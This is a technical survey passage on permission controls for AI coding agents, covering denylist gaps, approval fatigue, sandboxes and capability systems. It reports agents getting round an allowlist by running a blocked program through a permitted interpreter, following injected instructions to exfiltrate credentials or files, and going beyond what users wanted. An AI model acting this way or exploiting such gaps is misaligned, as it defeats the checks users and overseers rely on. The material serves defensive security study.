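The prompt for a desktop task is in a file on the user's disk, and any edit takes effect at the next run. An agent that can write to that file can change what an existing task does, just as it could change the script in a nightly cron job. The file doesn't contain the schedule or the project folder, so editing it can't change those. Users can see a task's past runs and revoke its saved approvals on the task's page in the app.

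Cloud tasks run even when the user's computer is off. By default, Claude can read from and write to all of the user's connected services during a task. A user who only wants a report should remove the services the task doesn't need. The saved prompt instructs the model but doesn't count as the user's consent to particular actions during a run, which is a useful protection because nobody may be watching when the task starts. On team and enterprise plans, an owner can turn cloud tasks off for everyone, which also stops existing tasks.

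OpenAI's *Automations* describes a simpler arrangement in Codex, where automations run in the user's default sandbox mode. If that mode is read-only, any tool call that needs to change a file, use the network or control an app fails, so the operating system's restrictions still apply when nobody is there to approve actions. But users can create an automation from an ordinary conversation, and someone who chose read-only just for that conversation could end up with an automation that can write if their default is less restrictive. Making read-only the default would avoid this, and administrators can also limit which sandbox modes Codex may use.

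An agent's own scheduler can weaken its permissions, as a flaw in OpenClaw shows. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-62202* (2026), OpenClaw's scheduled jobs let less trusted callers regain command-running tools that its policy had denied them. NixOS's *OpenClaw 2026.6.1 < 2026.6.9 Privilege Escalation via Cron* lists the affected versions as 2026.6.1 up to, but not including, 2026.6.9. The flaw was in OpenClaw's own scheduler, so restricting the operating system's cron wouldn't have fixed it.

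GitLab's *GHSA-57r2-h2wj-g887* (2026) describes an earlier OpenClaw flaw that let output from some isolated scheduled runs appear in the main session as a trusted system event. GitLab lists the severity as low because the flaw didn't directly bypass the tool policy or the sandbox. But it could make prompt injection more effective, since hostile text from a scheduled run would reach the main session's model labeled as trusted.

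## How well allowlists, denylists and read-only modes do in tests

All four premises can fail, so a list of read-only commands can't guarantee that an agent changes nothing. A list with gaps may still stop most of the harmful commands an agent tries. Whether it does depends on how the model reacts to a refusal and whether an attacker knows the gaps.

### Gaps in 1,709 denylists

People usually write denylists to prevent a result, such as the deletion of a file, but the rules can only describe commands, and many commands can produce the same result. Chen and Lin's *One Goal, Many Commands* (June 2026) measured how often real denylists leave some of those commands out. It covered 1,709 lists from GitHub projects, with 13,332 rules in total. Of the lists, 1,000 were for Claude Code, 573 for OpenCode and 136 for Codex.

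Chen and Lin had to infer from the rules what each list's author wanted to prevent. They define an operation as a change from one state of the machine to another. A denylist *L* blocks an operation *o* if it blocks at least one command that performs *o*. It blocks *o* fully only if, for every command *c* on the machine,

*c* performs *o* ⇒ *L* blocks *c*.

The list is incomplete for *o* if it blocks one such command but misses another. If it blocks none of them, it doesn't count as incomplete, because its author may have meant to allow *o*.

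The study covers seven file operations: reading, writing, creating, deleting and copying a file, and changing its permissions or owner. Chen and Lin's program, ShellSieve, has a language model read the documentation for each command on a standard Debian Linux system and propose ways to use the command for these operations. ShellSieve then runs each proposal in a sandbox on new test files. To check for reading, for example, it puts a random token in a file and looks for the token in the command's output. If a proposal fails, ShellSieve gives the model the error and lets it try again, up to five times.

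Because of this check, every gap that ShellSieve reports works, although the model may have missed others. The whole evaluation took three hours and cost $25, so an attacker could easily afford to search a single list the same way.

Depending on the operation, between 69.0% and 98.6% of the lists that tried to block it were incomplete. The lists from the most popular projects did best on four of the seven operations, but there were only 11 such lists. At least 44% of the lists in every group were incomplete, whether Chen and Lin grouped them by popularity or by agent.

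A list that blocks every command a model normally uses to delete files can still fail this test if it misses a single obscure one. We can therefore learn a lot from the percentages about what a determined attacker could do, but little about how often an agent would get past the list by accident.

Chen and Lin found support for two reasons why commands get past the lists. The first is that list writers don't know about some commands. For most operations, the less widely used a command was, the more likely it was to get past the lists. The second is versatility. Commands that could perform several of the operations got past a median of 664 lists, compared with 281 for commands that could perform only one. Chen and Lin think list writers leave versatile commands off on purpose, because agents need them for harmless work. That is plausible, but a command that can perform more operations also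 has more lists to get past, so its count could be higher whatever the list writers intended. Interviewing them would settle the question better than counting commands.

A denylist meant to stop a file from being read would need another 217 commands on average, compared with 54 for deletion and only 3 for changing a file's permissions. Closing every gap in a denylist at once would take 180 additions on average and as many as 603. Many of the missing commands also have ordinary uses, so a complete denylist would probably block some of the agent's work.

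Vendors also struggle to make their lists complete. Claude Code's auto mode has a built-in list of commands that can run arbitrary code, which it sends to the classifier even if a user's allow rule would let them through. Chen and Lin found that this list was incomplete and reported the gap to Anthropic. Anthropic had already conceded in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* that "any list will inevitably be incomplete".

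### Attacks on six working agents

Chen and Lin tested lists without an agent. In HarnessSecurity-Bench, published in October 2026, Zhu and colleagues tested lists, other controls and project trust while an agent worked under attack. They first surveyed 40 harnesses for ten kinds of security mechanism. Of the 400 possible cases, they confirmed that the harness had the mechanism in 205 and lacked it in 83, and they couldn't determine the rest. They found read-only modes in 31 harnesses, and users have to turn the mode on in 30 of them.

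Zhu and colleagues then ran 2,500 trials on six of the harnesses: Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI, gptme, Qwen Code and GitHub Copilot. Every trial used the model GLM-5.2, and the hostile material in the projects usually presented a harmful action as a routine step. Where a product allowed it, they ran the same task with a control on and off. They measured both the attacker's effects and how much of the requested work the agent completed.

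| Control | Attack success, control off | Attack success, control on | Work completed, control off | Work completed, control on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-approval | 29.2% | 95.6% | 77.1% | 95.4% |
| Allowlist | 98.1% | 50.0% | 99.2% | 97.7% |
| Denylist (four harnesses) | 41.7% | 1.3% | 94.6% | 99.8% |
| Read-only mode | 8.3% | 0.8% | 69.8% | 35.8% |
| Network isolation | 57.1% | 0.8% | 90.9% | 66.4% |

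The table can't be used to rank the controls, because each row comes from a different pair of tasks with its own attacks. The attacks used to test allowlists nearly always worked when there was no allowlist, while those used to test read-only mode rarely worked even without it.

Auto-approval is the only setting in the table that removes protection when turned on. With it on, the harness skipped its approval requests, and nearly every attack succeeded. With it off, a second model reviewed the requests instead of a person, so the 29.2% figure doesn't measure how well a human user would have done.

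Network isolation stopped almost every attack in its two tasks, but it also stopped legitimate work that needed the network. One task required the agent to install a software package that secretly sent data to the attacker during installation. With the network blocked, the agent couldn't download the package, so no data reached the attacker. Of the 162 checks on legitimate work that the agents no longer passed, 161 required network access.

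Read-only mode cut attack effects from 10 in 120 checks to 1 in 120, but these counts are too small to measure the benefit precisely. It also cut the work completed by about half, mostly because the tasks required lasting changes. Someone who turns on read-only mode presumably doesn't want those changes, so the loss matters less than it appears to in the table. Still, developers are unlikely to leave the mode on all day, because much of their work requires such changes.

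On average, allowlists halved attack success and barely affected the agents' work, but the protection varied widely between products. Attack success fell from 93.3% to 18.3% in Qwen Code and from 100% to 23.3% in Claude Code, but only from 95% to 80% in Codex and from 100% to 95% in gptme.

Denylists did best on these figures, and the agents completed slightly more work with them. Some attacks had spoiled the work, for instance by getting the agent to copy a secret signing key into a report. When the denylist blocked the copying, the report passed its check. Zhu and colleagues couldn't turn off the denylists in Codex and gptme, where attacks succeeded in 10% and 40% of checks respectively.

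### Why an incomplete list can still help

Most denylists are incomplete, yet denylists stopped nearly all the attacks in HarnessSecurity-Bench. Both can be true because a gap helps an attacker only if the agent finds and uses it.

Suppose the harness refuses a share *b* of an agent's first attempts at a harmful action, and after a refusal the agent finds another way in a share *r* of cases. If every attempt that gets past the list succeeds, the attack succeeds in a share

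1 − *b*(1 − *r*)

of cases. If the list catches 90% of first attempts and the agent gets around one refusal in five, the attack succeeds 28% of the time. Without the list it would have succeeded every time. These numbers are only an illustration, but they show that a list can prevent most attacks while still having gaps.

Two trials of Qwen Code show the difference *r* makes. In both, hostile text told the agent that it had to run a checking program, which the allowlist didn't permit. In one trial, the gate blocked the program. The agent finished its real work, then ran the program through a language interpreter that the allowlist permitted, and all three of the attacker's intended effects occurred. In the other trial, the agent did the same work but never ran the program, and none of those effects occurred.

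An attacker can also lower *b*. In the allowlist tasks, the hostile text named programs that the list would refuse, so the gate could catch the attack's first command. An attacker who had read the list could name a permitted command that does the same damage, in which case *b* is zero and the list gives no protection. Chen and Lin assume that attackers have read the list, which is realistic for a public project that stores its agent settings with its code.

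The value of *r* probably varies between models too, and Zhu and colleagues used only one. Their results are good evidence that lists stop ordinary mistakes and attacks written without the list in mind, but much weaker evidence about how well lists work against an attacker who has studied a particular product.

### Commands chosen to get through

Li's live trials come closer to that attacker, because Li chose commands that the gates were known to misjudge. Two models, OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna and DeepSeek's deepseek-v4.1-flash, ran the commands in the complete products. For seven of the products, Li set up rules that should have prevented the commands' effects.

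With those rules in place, the forbidden effect occurred in 32 of 33 trials with the OpenAI model and 24 of 33 with the DeepSeek model. With both models, it occurred at least once in every one of the seven products. In control trials, the harnesses ran harmless commands and blocked openly forbidden ones, which shows that the rules were active throughout.

The gates account for little of the DeepSeek model's lower figure. In six of its nine trials without a forbidden effect, the model declined to run any shell command. In two more, it wrapped the command inside another one, and Mistral Vibe referred the wrapped command to the user. In the ninth, Qwen Code blocked the command, as it did when the OpenAI model submitted the same one. Across all 66 trials, that was the only prepared command that a gate stopped when a model submitted it unchanged.

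Li prompted the models directly to run these commands, so the trials show that the effects are possible in real products, not how often they would happen in ordinary use. A smaller set of trials put the instructions in a project's README file, where a real attacker might put them. In OpenCode, the OpenAI model produced the effect in 4 of 4 trials and the DeepSeek model in 2 of 4. In Roo Code, they did so in 5 of 5 and 1 of 5. The choice of model made a large difference, but someone who relies on the model to refuse is no longer relying on the permission rules.

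### What users do when the gate asks

A gate can refer doubtful commands to the user, but this helps only if the user looks at them. Chen and Lin argue that users mostly don't, citing the 93% approval rate for Claude Code's manual prompts. They conclude that asking the user is now little different from allowing the command.

Anthropic gave that figure without a sample size or a breakdown of the requests, and it gave a newer figure of 97% in August 2026. Neither figure proves that users are careless, because if 97 of every 100 requests are harmless, a perfectly careful user would approve those 97. To measure attention, researchers have to know which requests users should have refused.

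Anthropic commissioned a study in which 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks without knowing what the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, while the auto mode classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of the time when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% of the time when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

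This is much better evidence of approval fatigue, the loss of attention that comes from answering too many prompts. But it is a vendor's own study, published to explain why auto mode would become the default, and the testers had no projects of their own at risk. The classifier did somewhat worse in an earlier test on real cases, missing 17% of 52 actions in which Claude had gone beyond what Anthropic employees wanted.

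People did better in an experiment outside Anthropic. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, some of which went beyond what the agent should have done. When the agent asked about every action, participants approved 40.3% of the overreaching ones. The short session may explain part of the difference, since nobody had to answer 50 prompts. Other participants wrote rules in advance. In the initial sample, their rules and later decisions together blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than asking every time, which is a bad sign for allowlists that users write themselves.

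Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, also surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. So did 61% of those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code. Reviewing code doesn't replace reviewing commands, because a command can delete data or expose a secret without leaving a trace in the code. Among developers who knew of a security incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who didn't. Heavier use doesn't seem to explain this difference, which remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents.

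The prompts themselves are part of the problem. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents harming people's files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those cases, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, including some of the same cases, the user didn't have enough information to decide because the prompt showed the command but not what it would do to the files. Even a short, familiar command can run a script with almost any effect.

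Tired users also change their settings. According to Anthropic, 62% of Claude Code users have bypassed permission checks or turned off approval prompts for at least one shell command. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks bypassed. Many users have written allow rules for language interpreters, and such rules permit nearly anything in practice.

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. They warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than a stable preference. A harness that turns repeated approvals into a lasting rule could therefore keep allowing actions that the user approved only out of fatigue.

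### Five prompts or forty-six

A gate can reduce the number of prompts by allowing more commands, but it may then allow some that it should have stopped. Li measured both kinds of error on ordinary commands with no attack in them, of which 161 only read and 316 did something else. The third column below applies each product's referral rate to a session with 200 reading commands.

| Product | Reading commands referred to the user | Prompts in 200 reads | Over-allows, of 316 |
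|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen Code | 1.86% | about 4 | 53 |
| Roo Code | 2.48% | about 5 | 12 |
| OpenCode | 2.48% | about 5 | 48 |
| Gemini CLI | 3.73% | about 7 | 39 |
| Continue | 11.18% | about 22 | 18 |
| Mistral Vibe | 17.39% | about 35 | 2 |
| Codex | 22.98% | about 46 | 2 |

Cline isn't in the table because Li couldn't give it a matching policy. Cline's standard check referred none of the reading commands and allowed 219 of the other commands.

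As Li configured them, Roo Code would interrupt a developer about 5 times in a session with 200 reading commands, and Codex would interrupt about 46 times. But Codex over-allowed only 2 of the 316 other commands, compared with 12 for Roo Code. The estimate of 46 prompts seems realistic, since Codex approved 73% of the reading steps in one set of recorded agent sessions, which would mean about 54 prompts in 200.

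The extra caution helps less if the user approves nearly everything. Suppose Codex asks the user about all ten of the additional commands it doesn't allow. A user who refused them at the rate of Anthropic's testers would stop one or two of the ten. At the refusal rate in the simulated-day experiment, the user would stop about six. These figures are only a rough guide because many of the ten might be harmless changes that the user would be right to approve. But the 46 unnecessary prompts would also make the user less likely to notice an important one.

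More prompts don't always mean fewer wrongly allowed commands. Mistral Vibe wrongly allowed as few commands as Codex with fewer interruptions, and Roo Code wrongly allowed far fewer than OpenCode with the same number of interruptions. Li's ShellPlan referred 7.45% of the reading commands for approval and wrongly allowed none. Vendors can therefore reduce both wrongly allowed commands and unnecessary prompts.

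A comparison of gates needs results for both ordinary commands and attacks, because a good result on ordinary commands doesn't predict how a gate will do under attack. Roo Code looks like one of the better choices in this table, but it did worst of all on Li's cases of unusual shell syntax.

For sessions that must stay read-only, a harness can refuse every command that it would otherwise refer to the user. This prevents a tired user from approving a harmful command, but it doesn't stop the commands that the gate wrongly allows. With a gate as cautious as the one Li tested in Codex, the agent would also lose about 46 of its 200 reads and have to get that information some other way.

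## Limits enforced by the operating system

A sandbox can stop a harmful command even if nobody recognized it as harmful. Programs can open files and network connections only through the kernel, the core of the operating system. If the harness sets limits in the kernel before a command starts, the kernel applies them to every file and connection the command's programs try to open.

### How the kernel refuses a write

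Many Linux sandboxes use namespaces, a kernel feature that gives a process its own version of part of the system, such as the folder tree, the list of running processes or the network. The tool Bubblewrap lets users set up namespaces without administrator rights.

Suppose a harness runs its commands in a read-only bubblewrap sandbox, and the gate mistakenly approves a `sort` command that would overwrite a file in the user's home folder:

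1. The harness starts bubblewrap, which asks the kernel for new namespaces and makes the computer's files available in them as read-only.
2. Bubblewrap starts the shell inside those namespaces. The shell interprets the command and starts `sort`, which inherits the same namespaces.
3. `sort` asks the kernel to open the file for writing.
4. The kernel looks the file up in the namespace, finds that it is read-only there, and returns an error, even though the user's account owns the file.
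5. `sort` prints the error and exits, and the harness passes the message to the model.

The kernel never receives the command string, so it can't parse it incorrectly. A command hidden from the gate, an unexpected option and a hostile setting in the project would all lead to the same request, which the kernel would refuse. For changes to local files, the first three premises therefore don't matter, because nobody has to parse the command correctly, know what every program can do, or check the program's surroundings.

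A child process starts with its parent's restrictions and can't remove them, so the limits on `sort` also apply to a compressor that `sort` starts, and the limits on Git apply to its hooks. Flowsh, a shell for AI agents that controls where information flows, goes further by running each command in its own bubblewrap sandbox, with no inherited environment variables and no direct way to exchange messages with programs outside it (*Flowsh*, 2026).

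The fourth premise, that nothing left behind runs later with more authority, also mostly stops mattering if the agent can't write anywhere, because a command that can't create or change a file can't leave a script for someone else to run. It still matters if the sandbox has a writable folder, or if a command can use a service outside the sandbox to do the work, as in the nono flaw.

### Landlock, system-call filters and Seatbelt

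Linux has two other mechanisms that sandboxes often combine with namespaces. One is Landlock, which lets a program give up some of its own access before it runs anything else. Its rules can limit which files a process opens and how, which network ports it uses, and which outside processes it communicates with. Unlike namespaces, which change what a process finds when it looks for a file, Landlock leaves the file in place and refuses access.

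Linux's seccomp feature filters system calls, which limits the kinds of request that a process can make to the kernel. For example, a filter can block all requests to create a certain kind of connection. It can't make a file read-only by name, because it receives only the name's memory address and can't read the name itself. A sandbox therefore needs Landlock or namespaces for rules about particular folders.

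*Sandlock* (2026) presents a sandbox for agents that combines Landlock with system-call filters. The kernel enforces fixed rules, and a supervising process handles only decisions that depend on what happens during the run. The sandbox adds about 5 milliseconds to a command's startup, so speed is a weak reason for leaving commands unconfined. *Sandlock* criticizes launchers such as bubblewrap because they cannot limit connections to particular websites. Agent products that use bubblewrap add this limit with a proxy, a program that relays network traffic and can refuse some of it.

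macOS has a built-in framework called Seatbelt. The harness supplies a profile of what a command may do, and the operating system refuses anything else.

*Harness Engineering* (2026), a source-code study of eleven harnesses, describes how Codex uses the operating system to restrict commands. On Linux, Codex uses bubblewrap to make the whole file system read-only, except for any folders that commands are allowed to write to. It also gives commands separate network and process namespaces, and keeps Landlock as a fallback for older setups. On macOS it uses Seatbelt, and on Windows it runs commands with reduced rights.

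Gemini CLI has a built-in sandbox too, and Claude Code has one that users can turn on. OpenCode has none and relies on its command rules. Two other agents, Hermes and Pi, also lack one. Hermes relies on the environment it runs in for confinement, and Pi's developers deliberately left a sandbox out because a partial one "would be easy to misunderstand as a security boundary". Their worry is reasonable, but users of OpenCode, Hermes and Pi have to confine the agent themselves.

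### Containers and virtual machines

A harness can also run in a container, a packaged environment with its own files and processes. Containers on Linux normally use namespaces as well, so they share the host's kernel. A virtual machine has its own kernel, and a program inside it must get past both that kernel and the software running the virtual machine to reach the host.

*How we contain Claude across products* (Anthropic, May 2026) describes a different approach for each of three products. In the claude.ai chat service, Claude runs code in a temporary container on Anthropic's servers. The container uses gVisor, which handles most kernel requests itself instead of passing them to the host. Developers need Claude Code to work with their own files and tools, so it has an operating-system sandbox. Claude Cowork, a desktop agent for general office work, runs code in a virtual machine that can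 access only the folder the user selects and a settings folder.

Anthropic chose the stronger boundary, a virtual machine, for Cowork partly because Cowork's users can't be expected to judge shell commands. But early versions of Cowork couldn't respond at all when the virtual machine failed to start, so Anthropic moved the part that communicates with the model outside it. Companies' security software also can't inspect what happens inside the virtual machine, which makes attacks harder for security teams to notice.

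### What Codex's read-only sandbox stopped

Li tested whether Codex's sandbox would stop the writes that gates had missed. Li ran three sets of commands in the read-only sandbox of Codex 0.171.0 on Linux, without the approval rules. One set came from published advisories, another gave inspection programs unusual arguments, and the third changed files in the project, including Git's records. Without a sandbox, every command broke the read-only policy.

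| Test set | Commands | Lasting file changes in the sandbox | Commands that an allow rule took out of the sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published advisories | 33 | 0 | 7 |
| Inspection programs | 55 | 0 | 39 |
| Changes to the project | 28 | 0 | 15 |

Li found no lasting file change in any of the 116 runs. Codex's gate had allowed 39 of the 55 inspection commands, so the sandbox compensated for a poor gate. Li counted only file changes, not programs that started inside the sandbox without changing anything. The result is still much stronger evidence than a gate's good score on the same commands would be, because a sandbox only has to block the write, whereas a gate has to recognize each new way of changing a file.

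For the last column, Li added allow rules for common inspection programs. If every part of a command matched an allow rule, Codex ran it outside the sandbox, even in a session the user had started in read-only mode.

Li confirmed this with two models in the complete product. Each model ran five prepared commands. In all ten runs, Codex started no sandbox and the forbidden effect occurred. The rules removed a protection that had worked in every test without them.

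### Defect or documented behaviour?

Li classes this as a defect and calls it a confinement divergence. A divergence of this kind occurs when a command has a prohibited effect under the confinement that the gate selects, but would not have had it under the confinement that the user configured. In the notation used earlier, with the confinement added as a subscript, a command *s* shows the defect in state σ when

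Eff<sub>gate</sub>(*s*, σ) ∩ *P* ≠ ∅ and Eff<sub>user</sub>(*s*, σ) ∩ *P* = ∅.

Li proposes that approving a command should never relax the sandbox. The decision to prompt the user would then be separate from the decision about what the command can access.

OpenAI's documentation presents running commands outside the sandbox as the purpose of the rules. OpenAI's *Rules*, which predates version 0.171.0, introduces them as a way to control which commands do so, and defines an allow rule as one that makes Codex "run the command outside the sandbox without prompting". OpenAI also recommends such rules when a workflow needs a specific exception, since one exception is often better than wider access for every command.

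OpenAI (2026) describes a setup used by its own staff that requires Codex to run in a sandbox that either is read-only or allows writing to the project. Common harmless commands can run outside the sandbox without approval, such as viewing proposed code changes on GitHub or inspecting the state of a server cluster. Both of these need network access and usually the developer's login, which is probably why they don't work well inside the sandbox.

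So the behaviour was intended, at least for some uses, and a user who had read the page on rules could have predicted it. But Li's criticism is convincing for read-only sessions. OpenAI's security guide describes one read-only setup as letting Codex "only read files", and a user who adds a rule for `sort` has no obvious reason to expect the rule to override that limit. The user may think the rule only answers a prompt, when it also exempts the command from the sandbox.

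The exemption can also outlast the session. When a user adds a command to the allowlist from Codex's terminal interface, Codex saves the rule for future runs. Codex may propose the rule itself when it asks for approval. A user who accepts the rule during ordinary editing could therefore weaken a read-only session weeks later.

Each allow rule in Codex is best treated as permission for the command to do anything the user's account can do. For a session that must stay read-only, it is safer to have no allow rules and turn off approval prompts, which leaves the sandbox on. The user should then test the whole setup by asking the agent to write a harmless file. Codex can also run a single command under its sandbox, but that tests only the sandbox, and Li's results show that a sandbox can pass such a test and still not be used in a real session.

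The kernel no longer limits an exempted command to the sandbox, so the command's safety again depends on the gate and the four premises.

### How Claude Code commands can leave the sandbox

When a command fails in Claude Code's sandbox, Claude may ask to run it again outside the sandbox. In Manual mode, the user normally decides whether to allow this, and in auto mode the classifier does. But Anthropic warns that an allow rule matching the command also approves the second attempt, so the command can run outside the sandbox without a prompt. Unlike Codex in Li's tests, Claude Code tries the command inside the sandbox first, but a write blocked there can still succeed on the second attempt.

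Users can turn these retries off. They can also list commands that always run outside the sandbox, for tools that don't work inside it. Claude Code identifies those commands by their text, and Anthropic warns that a broad entry covers everything the tool can do. The risk is greater if the tool takes instructions from a file that the agent can edit. A project's settings can also add exemptions. Since version 2.1.282, Claude Code ignores a project's exemptions if an administrator or the user has set up the sandbox in certain ways.

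Anthropic contrasts Claude Code's sandbox with the first version of Cowork. In Claude Code, a process outside the sandbox decides whether to run each command inside it, and hostile text or a tired user can lead that process to make an exception. The first version of Cowork ran entirely inside its virtual machine, so no outside process could exempt a command.

If the sandbox can't start because a required program is missing or the platform doesn't support it, Claude Code runs commands without it by default. Windows is unsupported unless the user runs Claude Code inside Microsoft's Linux environment. Recent versions of Ubuntu also block the namespaces that bubblewrap needs until an administrator permits them. Users who depend on the sandbox can turn on a setting that makes Claude Code exit when the sandbox can't start.

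Codex handles this more cautiously. According to OpenAI, it won't run a command if macOS can't enforce the selected policy, and it rejects policies that its Linux or Windows sandbox doesn't support.

### What sandboxed commands can still read and write

By default, Claude Code's sandbox lets commands read files that hold passwords and access keys. If users name the files and environment variables they want protected, Claude Code can block access to the files and remove the variables before each command.

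It can also mask a credential on Linux. The command receives a placeholder, and the proxy replaces it with the real value when the command contacts an approved server. This works well for tools that need to log in, because a hostile program that receives only the placeholder can't print or copy the real credential.

In a February 2026 exercise at Anthropic, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked like routine setup work but included a request to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them away. Claude sent the credentials in 24 of the 25 runs. Because the instruction came from the user, a check for actions the user hadn't requested could not catch the theft. Blocking Claude from reading the file or reaching the destination would have stopped it.

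Most agents also need to write to some files. Li tested Codex's standard mode, which lets commands edit the project but not Git's records. The sandbox blocked all eight attempts to change those records and allowed all 20 changes to ordinary project files. In another 968 cases, no command made a lasting change outside the project.

The sandbox doesn't distinguish edits the user wants from edits they don't. Codex has a separate classifier for dangerous commands, but it labelled 27 of the 28 project-changing commands as safe, including some that delete files. Work the user has committed should survive an unwanted edit, because Git's records are read-only in this mode.

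Claude Code's sandbox protects only the hooks and configuration in the Git folder, so that the agent can still make commits. It also protects shell startup files in the project, editor settings, and the files from which Claude Code loads its own permissions and tools. On Linux, it deletes certain new files that would make Git treat the project folder as a bare repository. Users can't exempt individual protected files, and some ordinary Git operations fail because they need to replace a protected file.

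Scripts that a developer or a scheduled job later runs outside the sandbox remain a risk in both products.

### Network limits

A command that can't change a local file can still delete a remote database or send out a secret, so a sandbox has to limit network access separately. Codex turns off network access for commands by default. Claude Code's sandbox starts with no approved sites, and Claude Code prompts the user about each new one or, in auto mode, sends it to the classifier.

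On Linux, a command in Claude Code's sandbox runs in a network namespace with no outside connection. It can reach other machines only through a proxy that runs outside the sandbox and checks the name of each site. Programs that don't support the proxy, including most database drivers, fail to connect. The failure is safe but inconvenient, and it gives users a reason to exempt those programs from the sandbox.

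By default, the proxy doesn't decrypt traffic, so it can't inspect what a command sends. It also relies on the site name the program gives, and Anthropic warns that a hostile program may be able to use this to reach a site that isn't on the list. Users who need more protection can supply their own proxy that decrypts and inspects the traffic.

Data can leak even through a connection that really goes to an approved site. In one case an outside researcher reported to Anthropic, a file in a Cowork user's folder contained hidden instructions and an attacker's access key for Anthropic's service. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded other files from the folder to the attacker's account. The proxy allowed the upload because Cowork can't work without connecting to Anthropic's service.

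Anthropic fixed the flaw with a proxy that accepts only the session's own login. The company now assumes that an attacker could use any function of an approved site. Approving a site where anyone can upload files is therefore close to letting the agent send files to anyone.

Local sockets are also a risk because some connect to services with much more power than the sandboxed command, such as the one that manages containers. Claude Code can block these connections on Linux, but only if the user installs an optional system-call filter. Anyone using the sandbox as a security boundary should install it.

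### Tools outside the sandbox

Claude Code's sandbox applies to shell commands and the programs they start. Claude's built-in file and web tools follow the permission rules instead, so blocking a file in the sandbox doesn't by itself stop the file-reading tool from opening it. Hooks, local tool servers and several helper programs run with the user's full access. If Claude controls the screen, it uses the real desktop.

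Users can put all of these behind one boundary by running the whole of Claude Code in a container, a virtual machine or Anthropic's separate sandbox program. But a container can prevent bubblewrap from working inside it. Claude Code has a weaker mode for this case, which Anthropic recommends only if the container already provides the isolation the user needs.

OpenAI says that Codex users can turn off Codex's own sandbox if they intend a container to confine the agent instead. The container protects the rest of the computer, but a hostile project could still steal anything inside it, including the user's Codex login, so OpenAI advises turning the sandbox off only for trusted projects.

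Sandboxes can also have flaws. *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* (Smalley, 2026) reports one in the network filter of a widely used product.

### What confinement costs

Limits can also stop an agent from doing its job. Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026), in *Permission Denied*, measured this cost with Boundary-Bench, a tool that adds operating-system restrictions to existing tests of coding agents. Their August study covered 12 agents, each a particular model in a particular harness. The agents attempted 89 command-line tasks from a benchmark called Terminal-Bench, three times each under three policies:

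- **Control:** the agent had administrator rights, open network access and a writable file system.
- **Non-root:** the agent lost its administrator rights but kept the rest.
- **Strict:** the agent could reach only approved sites, write only to a small set of folders, and not regain any privileges.

Under the strict policy, all 12 agents completed fewer tasks and cost more to run. Claude Sonnet 5's success rate fell the most, by 18.3 percentage points, and its costs rose by 21.4%. Grok 4.5's success rate fell by only 7.1 points, but its costs rose by 167.3%. Agents usually kept working when they met a restriction, and in most of the additional failures they ran out of time or finished with a wrong solution.

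Davidovich and colleagues showed that 82 of the 89 tasks were still solvable under the strict policy, 50 with the benchmark's own solution and 32 with a new one that they wrote. The other seven required something the policy forbids, so the loss on those tasks was unavoidable. The remaining losses were avoidable in principle, because a solution existed and the agent didn't find it.

The results for the individual policies suggest that the drop came mainly from losing administrator rights, not from the sandbox. With Codex, GPT-5.6 Luna completed 71.9% of tasks under the control policy, 56.6% after losing administrator rights, and 53.9% under the strict policy. Grok 4.5 in its own harness completed 82.0%, 73.0% and 74.9% under the same three policies. An agent under an ordinary developer's account usually doesn't have administrator rights, so limits on files and the network may lower its completion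 rate by much less than 18 points.

The agents also didn't know about the restrictions until something failed. Describing the limits to the model at the start might prevent some of the wasted attempts, but the study didn't test this. With three attempts per task, small differences between agents could be chance. None of the policies was read-only, so the study doesn't replace HarnessSecurity-Bench's finding that read-only mode cut completed work by about half.

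Confinement can also save the user time. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* reports that the sandbox reduced permission prompts by 84% in internal use at the company, since Claude Code can run most sandboxed commands without asking. Anthropic gives no sample size, and its staff may not be typical users. If the figure holds elsewhere, a session with 50 prompts would have 8 instead. In Anthropic's study of paid testers, people were much more likely to refuse a dangerous command early in a session than after 50 prompts, so fewer prompts could make users more careful. That care would matter because many of the remaining prompts are requests to run a command outside the sandbox or to connect to a new site.

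## What a capability system guarantees

In a capability system, a program starts with no access, and whoever launches it gives it the files and connections it needs. A sandbox instead starts with everything the user's account can do and takes some of it away.

The idea of a capability is older than Unix. According to *Early Capability Architectures*, Dennis and Van Horn of MIT introduced the word "capability" in 1966, in the design of a hypothetical operating system for running several programs at once. Each computation had a list of capabilities. Each capability pointed to one object, such as a segment of memory, and specified whether the computation could read, write or execute it.

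### A reference that carries its own permission

Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), define a capability as an "unforgeable ticket" which proves that its holder may use the object named in it. Miller and Shapiro, in *Paradigm Regained* (2003), define it as a reference to anything other than fixed data, such as a number. In this definition, a reference designates an object, gives permission to use it and provides the means of using it, and a program can't separate the three.

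Other controls restrict programs too, and one of them even has the same name.

| Mechanism | What it records | Where a running program's rights come from |
|---|---|---|
| Permission rule in a harness | Patterns for the text of commands | The user's account, once the rule lets the command start |
| Access-control list | For each resource, the accounts that may use it | The account's entry in the list |
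| Linux "capabilities" | Which of the administrator's powers a process has | The power, which applies across the system |
| Capability in the strict sense | One resource and the permitted ways of using it | The reference the program holds |

Miller and colleagues argue that capabilities differ from access-control lists in ways that a common comparison leaves out. People often treat the two as views of the same table, which has a row for each program and a column for each file. An access-control list is a column, and a list of capabilities is a row. The table shows who has access at one moment, but not how anyone gains or passes on access, or how a program specifies which file it wants. A capability already points to the file, whereas an access-control list is stored with the file and refers to accounts, so the program needs a separate way to name the file.

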